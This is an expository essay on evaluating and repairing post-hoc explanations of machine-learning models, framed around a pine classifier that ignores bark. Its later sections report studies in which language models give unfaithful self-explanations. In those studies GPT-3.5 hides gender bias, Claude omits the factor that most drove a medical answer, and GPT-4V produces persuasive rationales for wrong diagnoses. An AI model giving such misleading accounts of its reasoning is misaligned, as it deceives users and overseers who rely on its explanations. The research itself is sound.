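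The theorem assumes that the expert decides whether to accept an answer based only on how plausible the explanation is. In practice, she might rely on the AI mainly when she is unsure of her own answer, and could then do better than either she or the AI would alone, without any help from the explanations. But the result does show that a missing feature can serve as a warning about a single prediction only if omissions are more common when the model is wrong.

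*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and says that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. This is true of the asthma rule, but an implausible explanation is useful only if it is also faithful. An explanation that highlights random patches is implausible too, and nobody learns anything about the model from it.

Much of the disagreement arises because an explanation's plausibility depends on both the model and the explanation method. If an explanation leaves out bark, a forester cannot tell from that alone whether the method is any good. But once queries have confirmed that the model ignores bark, she can use her knowledge of trees to judge whether this is a sensible way to identify a pine. Jin and colleagues allow for this, since they accept plausibility as an intermediate step towards goals such as detecting bias or checking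 a decision.

### Explanations or rationalisations

A more radical objection is that post-hoc explanations provide no real understanding of a model. If so, the forester should draw no conclusion from the missing bark. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold" and say they are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction. Rudin has similar suspicions. On this view the explanations are like people's rationalisations, which give respectable reasons for a decision reached in some other way.

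As Fleisher reconstructs the argument, the surrogate computes something different from the black box and does not perfectly match its outputs, so the explanation probably provides no significant understanding of the black box. He accepts both claims about the surrogate but denies that the conclusion follows, because many scientific models have the same defects and still help people understand things.

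Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, a deliberate falsehood that philosophers of science call an *idealisation*. A more accurate equation exists, but the ideal gas law is easier to use and close enough to the truth in many conditions. Fleisher argues that setting the interactions to zero also signals that they make no important difference to the pressure.

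He interprets LIME's zeros in the same way. A weight of exactly zero can be literally false, because the black box may use the feature in its calculations, but it indicates that the feature makes no important difference near this case. Larger changes to the feature might matter. This focus on small changes helps a loan applicant, who is more likely to be able to make a small change to her finances than an enormous one.

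The defence succeeds against the general objection, because a simplified account can be informative without being exact. But it is less helpful for missing features. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, and they know that its zero is a deliberate idealisation. LIME's zero comes out of a calculation, and the forester usually doesn't know whether it reflects the model, the sampling or the settings. When LIME sorted needle lengths into five ranges, for example, length could get a weight of zero, falsely suggesting that it was unimportant, even though the model relied on it heavily.

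The forester's interests also differ from the loan applicant's. She cannot change the tree's bark and does not want to. She wants to know whether the model will work on the next tree, which may be very different from this one, and she cannot learn this from an explanation that deliberately ignores large differences.

Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present. He mentions that different methods often disagree and that some can be deliberately manipulated. But he claims that nothing rules out good post-hoc explanations in principle, and that people should judge surrogates by the same standards as other scientific models, including how well they fit the evidence and predict new observations.

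Jacovi and Goldberg reach a compatible position by considering how explanations are tested. They expect that researchers will never find a perfectly faithful explanation method, and will keep finding counterexamples when they look for them. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They are also wary of Rudin's preference for models that people can understand directly, because someone has to test whether a model is understandable. For example, researchers had treated *attention*, the weights that some language models assign to words, as a built-in explanation, until experiments cast doubt on whether those weights showed how the models reached their answers.

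## Repairing the mismatch

A forester who sees that an explanation leaves out bark may need a better explanation, a better model, or a reason for the omission. Swapping the bark on many trees shows whether the model uses it. If it doesn't, testing the model where the needles are hard to see shows whether ignoring bark causes errors.

If the model uses bark and the explanation leaves it out, developers should repair the explanation. The right repair usually depends on why bark was left out, and may be more queries, other reference trees, a longer list, or terms for whole surfaces like those in BarkXAI. Developers can test the repair on two small models they have built themselves, only one of which uses bark. If bark then appears in both models' explanations, foresters still can't tell from an explanation whether a model uses it. Repairing the explanation doesn't change the model's predictions,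 so it can correct how much foresters trust the model without making the model more reliable.

### Training the model to use other evidence

If the model never received bark as an input, developers have to record the bark of the training trees and retrain the model. Even then, the model can make no use of bark if the needles are already enough to tell the training trees apart.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues let an expert correct a model through its explanations, a method they call *explanatory interactive learning*. The expert sees a prediction and its explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks the irrelevant part, and the software retrains the model to stop using it.

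One way to repair the mismatch is to add copies of the case to the training data, with the part the expert marked as irrelevant changed at random and the label kept the same. This works with any model and with explanations from LIME. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the patch's shade indicated the label, but in the test pictures it was random. The uncorrected network got 48% of the test pictures right. One altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%. The expert in this test was a simulation that marked every irrelevant part correctly.

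The other way adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. It requires access to the network's internals. Leaving out some weights for uneven classes, the objective is

loss = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ [A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂h]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability ŷ. In the second term, h is the network's late-layer activity at each location of the image. A is 1 at locations the expert marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so this term penalizes sensitivity to the marked locations. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

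Schramowski and colleagues applied this penalty to networks that detected a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. They photographed discs of leaf on a nutrient gel, in ordinary colour and with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network scored 99%, which seemed too good. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it identified infected leaves from the gel, which reflected light differently under them, and made little use of the disease spots. A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised the use of it in every image.

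| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral | 99% | 95% |
| Ordinary colour | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by its average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the whole image's average | 50% | 82% |

These are balanced accuracies, so 50% is no better than guessing. The correction lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the original hyperspectral images, but some of the lost accuracy had come from the gel, which would be of no use in a field. The corrected network did better than the uncorrected one when the gel provided no clue to the answer. Penalising the wrong feature also led the network to use the disease spots, as an expert would have expected. The correction was less successful for the network trained on ordinary colour images, which still partly relied on the background.

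A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so the penalty can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model requires needles of at least two inches. For a tree with four-inch needles, a slight change in length makes no difference, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though length decides the label. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also warns that gradients at single points may not reliably stop a model from using misleading features.

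The forester's problem differs from the plant physiologist's because the needles her model relies on are good evidence. Penalising the model for using them, or changing them at random, would make it worse. Adding copies of the training trees with the needle traits marked as unknown would make more sense. The model would then have to learn from the bark in those copies but could still use the needles wherever it had them.

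In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that changing the training data in a similar way helped more than correcting the explanations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading clue: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with the label, or a tint over the whole picture. Some networks also trained on copies that showed only the clothing. Others trained with a penalty for explanations that highlighted anything outside the clothing or did not match its outline. In the main test, the clue was random.

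Training on the clothing alone raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. The penalties on explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points, though they increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. The tint was harder to correct, since removing the background does not remove it. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy with random clues, so the accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated.

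They interpret the result through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A network can learn to produce explanations that look right without an equal change in what it relies on. The forester should therefore judge a retrained model by how it labels trees, not by its explanations.

Black-box explanations can still help find what needs correcting. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes a method that uses explanations such as LIME's to find misleading words in texts and then reduces the weight the model gives those words.

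### Choosing among equally accurate models

Ordinary training can produce many models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features, so developers may not need a special penalty. They can train several models, keep the most accurate, and choose one that relies on bark.

Of the three equally accurate models from the discussion of Shapley values, one uses only needles, one uses only bark, and one averages the two. If someone picks up needles from a neighbouring tree, the averaging model gives a score of 0.5, so the forester can see that the evidence conflicts, while the other two models give a confident answer.

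This choice lowers measurable accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 test trees, an accuracy of 97% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the test can hardly distinguish a model that scores 97% from one that scores 96.5%.

Developers should choose a model by querying the candidates, not by looking for bark in their explanations. Suppose they train 20 models that all ignore bark, and each model's explanation has an independent 5% chance of showing bark by mistake. The chance that at least one explanation shows it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who picked a model for that reason would still have one that ignores bark.

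### Explaining why a feature is absent

If the model ignores bark and works well without it, the forester needs to know why the bark made no difference. In *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023), Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues developed software that estimates what might surprise a reader and addresses it. It uses the training data to work out what a single trait would lead someone to expect, then compares that expectation with the prediction and the path through the decision tree.

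Their explanations begin with the expectation and then say why it failed. Suppose that 40% of the trees in a wood are loblollies, compared with 80% of those with cleaved bark and only 50% of those with bunched needles. Bark is then a better clue than bunched needles, one of the traits the model used. The explanation would read: "One might expect trees with cleaved bark to be loblollies more often than trees in general (80% against 40%). However, bark makes no difference here, because trees with long, bunched needles are almost certain to be loblollies."

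Maruf and colleagues compared such explanations with basic ones that only described the path through the decision tree. In one task, 41 people judged predictions about which children a childcare centre would accept, and in the other, 42 judged predictions about which customers would leave a telephone company. The table shows the number of responses in which people preferred each kind of explanation, leaving out those in which they preferred both or neither.

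| Possible surprise | Childcare: new, basic | Telephone: new, basic |
|---|---|---|
| The trait makes the predicted label unlikely | 33, 12 | 46, 21 |
| The trait fits the predicted label but had no effect | 8, 6 | 14, 20 |
| The trait suggests another particular label | 33, 13 | 23, 6 |
| The trait suggests another label and had no effect | 38, 14 | 34, 31 |

People generally preferred the new explanations, except in the second row, the case of the missing bark, where the two kinds did about equally well. The new explanations were about twice as long. In the childcare task, people who had already guessed the label correctly also found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information in them than in the basic ones. Most participants had no professional stake in the answer, and the researchers had shown them the percentages behind each expectation. A forester convinced that bark is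 essential might value the extra sentence more.

The software also needs a better test of whether a trait had an effect. It counts every trait on the path through the decision tree, so it would wrongly count bark for a single-needled pine in Kellogg's model.

In a second experiment, 89 people imagined they were patients, with an AI predicting their risk of heart disease, and chose follow-up questions. When their goal was to understand the AI's reasoning, the question about which factors it did not use ranked second out of six. The answer was that blood pressure, triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) and diabetes did not improve the AI's accuracy. A doctor could take this to mean that high blood pressure is harmless. The answer should add that, in data on 2,874 people, these factors did not help once the model had the others.

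Even a correct reason may lead people to agree without understanding. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words that models of product reviews use in surprising ways. "Problems" counts towards a positive review because satisfied customers write phrases like "no more problems". The researchers divided 300 people into six equal groups. One group got no help, and the others got one or two of three aids: a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive, examples of such reviews, or common phrases containing the word.

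Without help, people correctly judged whether a word was positive or negative about half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart alone made them more accurate, but it did not help them think of situations in which a customer would use the word that way. They also did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. Combining the chart with examples or phrases gave the best results.

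The study has an important limitation as a test of warranted trust. People also had to say whether an AI should treat each word as strong evidence, and the correct answer was always yes, so an aid that made people accept every feature would have scored perfectly. Qu and colleagues also studied surprising features that models use, not expected features that are missing. Still, their results suggest giving the forester more than a statement that the model is equally accurate without bark. She could also see photographs of species with similar bark, each showing the needles that distinguish them.

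### Using the expert's own concepts

Explanations can also use concepts that experts already know, as the dermatology system did. An *ontology* is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, for example that a loan applicant is a kind of person. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, used ontologies in a method called Trepan Reloaded. It fits a decision tree to a model's outputs to explain the whole model rather than single predictions.

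The original method, Trepan, chooses questions by *information gain*, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the model's output. Trepan Reloaded favours more general concepts, which its inventors expected people to find easier:

adjusted gain = gain × log(n_X) / log(n)

Here n is the number of concepts in the ontology and n_X is the number that feature X covers. If an ontology has 16 concepts, a feature that covers 8 keeps 75% of its gain, and one that covers 2 keeps 25%. A feature that is not in the ontology keeps none of its gain.

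In a study with 63 people, participants classified 94% of cases correctly with the new trees, compared with 87% with the original trees, and took an average of 24 seconds instead of 43. The trees' agreement with the neural networks fell only slightly, from 89.2% to 88.2% for a model of heart disease and by about 0.1 percentage points for a model of loan decisions.

But one of the loan trees that Confalonieri and colleagues print shows that this method can also create a mismatch. Their ontology had no concept for credit history, so the new tree left it out, although the original tree had used it. A loan officer might miss credit history as much as Kellogg missed bark. The study measured how well people could use the trees but did not test whether the trees contained what a specialist would expect.

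The adjustment can also add a feature that the model ignores. If bark and needles are correlated in the data, bark has some information gain even for a model that uses only needles. With a weight of 75%, a gain of 0.3 for bark becomes 0.225, while a gain of 0.6 for the number of needles, weighted at 25%, becomes 0.15. The explanation would then start with bark. Familiar concepts make an explanation easier to read, but developers still have to check that the model uses them.

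### Reporting accuracy for different groups of trees

After losing faith in explanations, Kellogg suggested measuring a model's accuracy on many subsets of the data, a common technique in fairness research. In his invented example, a loblolly detector is 98% accurate overall but only 10% accurate on white pines. The method requires only black-box access to the model and a set of trees of known species.

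The two figures can both be true only if white pines are rare in the test. Errors on white pines alone would bring overall accuracy below 98% if they made up more than about 2.2% of the trees. Suppose they make up 2%. The detector must then be right about 99.8% of the other trees. In a forest where 30% of the trees are white pines, its accuracy would be

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 99.8% = 73%

This helps a forester more than a missing bark weight does in deciding whether to use the detector there. But she could use the figure for white pines as a warning about a single tree only if she already knew it was a white pine. Groups she can recognise without knowing the species would be more useful, such as young trees or trees with their needles out of reach. The figure for the second group would directly test her worry about bark.

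Accuracy measured on a small group is uncertain. If a test of 1,000 trees includes 20 white pines and the detector gets two right, its true accuracy on white pines could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Someone also has to think of the right groups to test, and an expert's surprise at a missing feature can suggest one.

Kellogg later called this idea a dead end too, because the general public does not think in numbers. That objection is weaker when the reader is a specialist, and developers could put the result in words, such as "Do not use this where white pines are common."

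### Measuring whether trust is warranted

Adjusting an explanation until experts approve of it does not change the model. If a model labels trees only by their needles, a developer could switch to Shapley values that keep the correlations in the data, and bark would get half the credit. Foresters might then trust the model more, although it would label every tree as before. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study likewise trusted a bail model far more when its explanation hid race and gender.

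Schramowski and colleagues also showed that explanations affect trust independently of predictions. They had 106 people watch a simulated model learn to label a small picture positive if both top corners were white. Everyone saw the same predictions, which were all correct by the end. Some saw explanations that highlighted both corners, while others saw explanations that settled on two pixels at the top right and missed the left corner. People trusted the model less when the explanation was wrong, even if the predictions were right. Participants could not correct the explanations, so the study does not show whether correcting them would have increased trust.

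To test whether a new explanation produces warranted trust, researchers have to count separately how often experts accept the model's right and wrong answers. Suppose the model is right in 85 of 100 cases, and the explanation changes the experts' behaviour as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 85 | 80 | 84 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 15 | 5 | 11 |
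| All answers accepted | 85 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 88 |

The last row assumes that an expert who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one. After the change, she accepts ten more answers, but she accepts 73% of the wrong ones instead of 33%, and her correct decisions fall from 90 (80 + 10) to 88 (84 + 4).

The assumption holds if there are only two possible answers, such as "loblolly" and "not loblolly". With many species, an expert may reject a wrong answer and still choose the wrong species. If she finds the right one in only half of those cases, she makes 85 correct decisions before the change and 86 afterwards, so the new explanation helps slightly. If she finds it in two thirds of them, both versions lead to the same number of correct decisions. Researchers therefore have to record the expert's final answer as well as whether she accepted the model's.

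A study would need nearly 4,000 independent decisions with each explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%. Detecting the rise in accepted wrong answers would take only about 25 wrong answers with each explanation. Researchers can include extra wrong answers, as Morrison and colleagues did with birds, and weight the results by how often the model is wrong in practice. But experts who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

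## Explanations written by language models

Kellogg thinks the best solution to the mismatch is a machine that people can question. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reply in ordinary words, and a reader who finds something surprising can ask about it. He compares this to talking to an eight-year-old who claims to have cleaned her room. A doubtful parent asks for details or rephrases the question, and gets suspicious if the answers keep changing. People already judge one another this way, so he expects anyone can learn when to trust a language model.

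In 2023, he still wanted language models to flag the parts of an answer they were unsure of and to adapt to the listener, as he does when he describes the same software to a salesperson and to an engineer. A forester could then ask "What about the bark?" and get a reply in her own terms, which a bar chart can't provide.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial that casts doubt on his optimism about ordinary users. Nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. Those who used language models decided no better than those who relied on online searches or their own judgement. They often didn't know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good and bad recommendations that were hard to tell apart. The trial was about medical advice, not explanations of predictions, but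 it shows that being able to ask a model questions is not always enough to improve people's decisions.

### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can simply put attribution scores into prose, after the pine model has made the prediction and SHAP has computed the scores. Kellogg calls language models "word calculators" because they are good at reformatting text. The prose will repeat any error in the scores, including a false zero for bark. But anyone who has the scores can check the prose against them. If bark scored zero and the prose cites it as a reason, that reason did not come from the scores.

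A language model can also explain a prediction made by another model that it cannot inspect. If someone gives it a photograph and the label "loblolly" and asks for the reason, it can point out what in the photograph fits a loblolly. But it has no information about what the other model used, so its explanation is at best a justification in Miller's sense.

Developers may still want to divide the work this way, because a specialised model may predict better. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) took a neural network designed in 2015, trained it further on skin images, and compared it with two leading language models. The network correctly diagnosed 62% of 200 skin lesions, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each managed 42%. This was one dermatologist's own test, and the lesions were harder to diagnose than usual, since each had worried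 a clinician enough to order a biopsy.

A language model can also explain its own prediction, and researchers call this explanation a *self-explanation*. It could be faithful, since it comes from the same model that made the prediction, but nothing guarantees that it is.

### Why bark may appear in the explanation anyway

Language models learn from texts that include tree identification guides, which describe bark. A model's explanation of why a tree was labeled a loblolly pine may therefore mention bark whether or not bark affected the label. Kellogg, who noticed that bark was missing from the decision tree, would see it in this explanation and have no reason to be suspicious.

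Suppose a language model mentions bark in 95% of its explanations when bark affected the label and in 90% when it did not. If the forester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that bark mattered, an explanation that mentions bark should raise that chance only to 51%. An explanation that omits bark should lower it to 33%, a larger change. Asking the model whether it used the bark may not help, because the reply is also generated text.

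### Changing the bark to test the explanation

The forester can test a self-explanation with only black-box access. She describes a tree to the language model and records the label and reasons it gives. Then she changes only the bark in the description and checks whether the label changes.

| | Explanation mentions bark | Explanation leaves bark out |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes with the bark | Faithful | Unfaithful |
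| Label stays the same | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use these four outcomes to score a model over many cases. The score is the correlation between whether a change affected the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a and b are the case counts in the top row of the table, from left to right, and c and d are those in the bottom row. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention the change exactly when it mattered, and 0 means that they mention it equally often whether or not it mattered.

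Suppose changing the bark alters the label of 20 trees out of 100. The explanations mention bark for 18 of those 20 trees and for 72 of the other 80. Then ad and bc are both 144, so the score is zero. A test that looked only at the 20 trees where bark mattered would have scored the model at 90%. Cheah and colleagues point out that some earlier tests did this.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. Removing a comma or asking for an explanation can change a language model's answer. A tester can deal with much of this by asking for an explanation every time, repeating each question, and measuring how often a harmless rewording changes the label. If rewording changes 6% of labels and replacing the bark changes 8%, the test shows very little, but if replacing the bark changes 40%, the effect of rewording hardly matters.

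### How often the stated reasons match the causes

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues as one of the first to document unfaithful explanations by language models. Turpin and colleagues asked models questions designed to elicit biased answers and found that the models' explanations hid the bias.

Matton and colleagues give a similar example. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. Because they consistently left gender out, Kellogg's suspicious parent could not have discovered its influence by repeating the question, but swapping the genders revealed it.

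To measure this more generally, they had a second language model rewrite each question with one piece of information changed or removed. They defined the effect of that information as the average shift in the answers:

effect = average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model answers "loblolly" 90% of the time for cleaved bark and 50% for smooth bark, and "not loblolly" otherwise, the effect is about 0.51. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations implied that each piece of information mattered. The table shows the scores with 90% intervals.

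| Model | Questions that invite social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The explanations were only loosely connected to the causes, especially in medicine. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both tasks, but each score is based on only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

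One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor would expect to read about vital signs, and would be unlikely to notice that the explanation had left out the information that most affected the answer.

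Newer results are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the edits that models proposed as explanations changed the models' answers. Larger models did better, and their edits also came closer to the evidence people considered important. But prompts that guided the models with rationales made the edits agree more with people while making them less faithful. A developer who used the prompt to make explanations satisfy foresters could also make them less faithful.

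Cheah and colleagues tried to train models to explain their answers more faithfully. They inserted words into questions, such as "secretly" into a story about someone staying late at work, and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not. For two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this training raised the correlation between an insertion changing the answer and the explanation mentioning it from near zero to as much as 0.66. The correlation reached 0.69 on a type of question the models had not trained on.

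In a separate experiment, they trained models to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models learned to do this about as well, but they still did not mention those insertions in their explanations. So an explanation can omit an influence even when the model can identify it. The training also carried over poorly between random words and statements of the user's opinion, so it may not carry over to bark either. The models were small, and those in Matton and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, so none of these scores come from the leading models of 2026.

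Unfaithful explanations can still be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and other language models a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Both people and language models predicted more accurately after reading the model's explanation. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points for a weaker language model predictor and 16 points for a stronger one.

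Part of that gain may come from the language models making more predictions, since they could decline to make one. An explanation can also help by revealing what a model has learned about a subject. If the forester reads in an explanation that loblollies have long needles, she can guess how the model will label a short-needled tree, even if the needles did not affect the label she asked about.

### Doctors and lay people reading generated explanations

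*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments on how expertise affects people's use of such explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases.

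All participants saw 12 images and an AI's diagnoses. Some saw only the AI's label and its confidence. Others also got a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a text by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4V received the photograph and the AI's diagnosis, with instructions to explain the diagnosis. It had no information about how the AI had reached that diagnosis, so any match between its explanation and the AI's actual process was accidental.

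The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each lay person saw. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without its help and 75.8% with it. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
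| Text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. People did better overall with the text because the AI was usually right. If they reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, they would do worse with the text than with the label and confidence alone. The overall differences between the four formats were not significant, but the text's extra harm when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

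Lay people were also poor judges of the text. When the AI was right, GPT-4V's text helped them more than heatmaps or similar images did, even among explanations that dermatologists had rated as low quality. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V produced the supporting explanation "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This reason looked sound because uneven shape is a standard warning sign of melanoma.

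The physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from cases in which the AI was right. This implies a gain of roughly 27 points in those cases. The text explanation helped physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points versus 25.8 for the label and confidence alone, though this difference was not significant. The text did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

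Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted bad advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's interpretation that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but accuracy is a weak test of it because the physicians were right about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her score would stay the same.

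The physicians also seem to have resisted good advice. If their unaided accuracy was similar on the images the AI got right, their first choice was still wrong for about six in ten of those images after they saw the AI's correct answer.

Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning people who were right only when the AI was right. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing every one of the two or three images the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. The students may therefore have deferred more, or they may have been less accurate on their own.

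Other doctors have been easier to mislead. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students checked an AI's findings on chest X-rays. They could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Text explanations made them rely on the AI too much, and adding a heatmap reduced this. They did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained medical errors, so checking an explanation against one's own knowledge can also lead to rejecting a correct answer.

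The order in which people saw the AI's answer affected deference more than overall accuracy. In half of the conditions in Xu and colleagues' study, participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and in the other half they saw the AI's from the start. Final accuracy did not differ significantly. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was also not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 percentage points, in the groups that read GPT-4V's text, or roughly four people in a group of about 19. Xu and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people were less accurate if they had seen its answer first. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

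The study offers some evidence that a fluent explanation will not easily change the judgement of an expert such as a forester. It does not test whether she would trust a model less because its explanation left out bark. Xu and colleagues did not vary whether the text mentioned a sign that doctors consider essential, and they did not check whether the AI had used the signs that GPT-4V cited. Participants also could not reply to the text or ask about omissions, so the experiment did not test the back-and-forth questioning that Kellogg values most.
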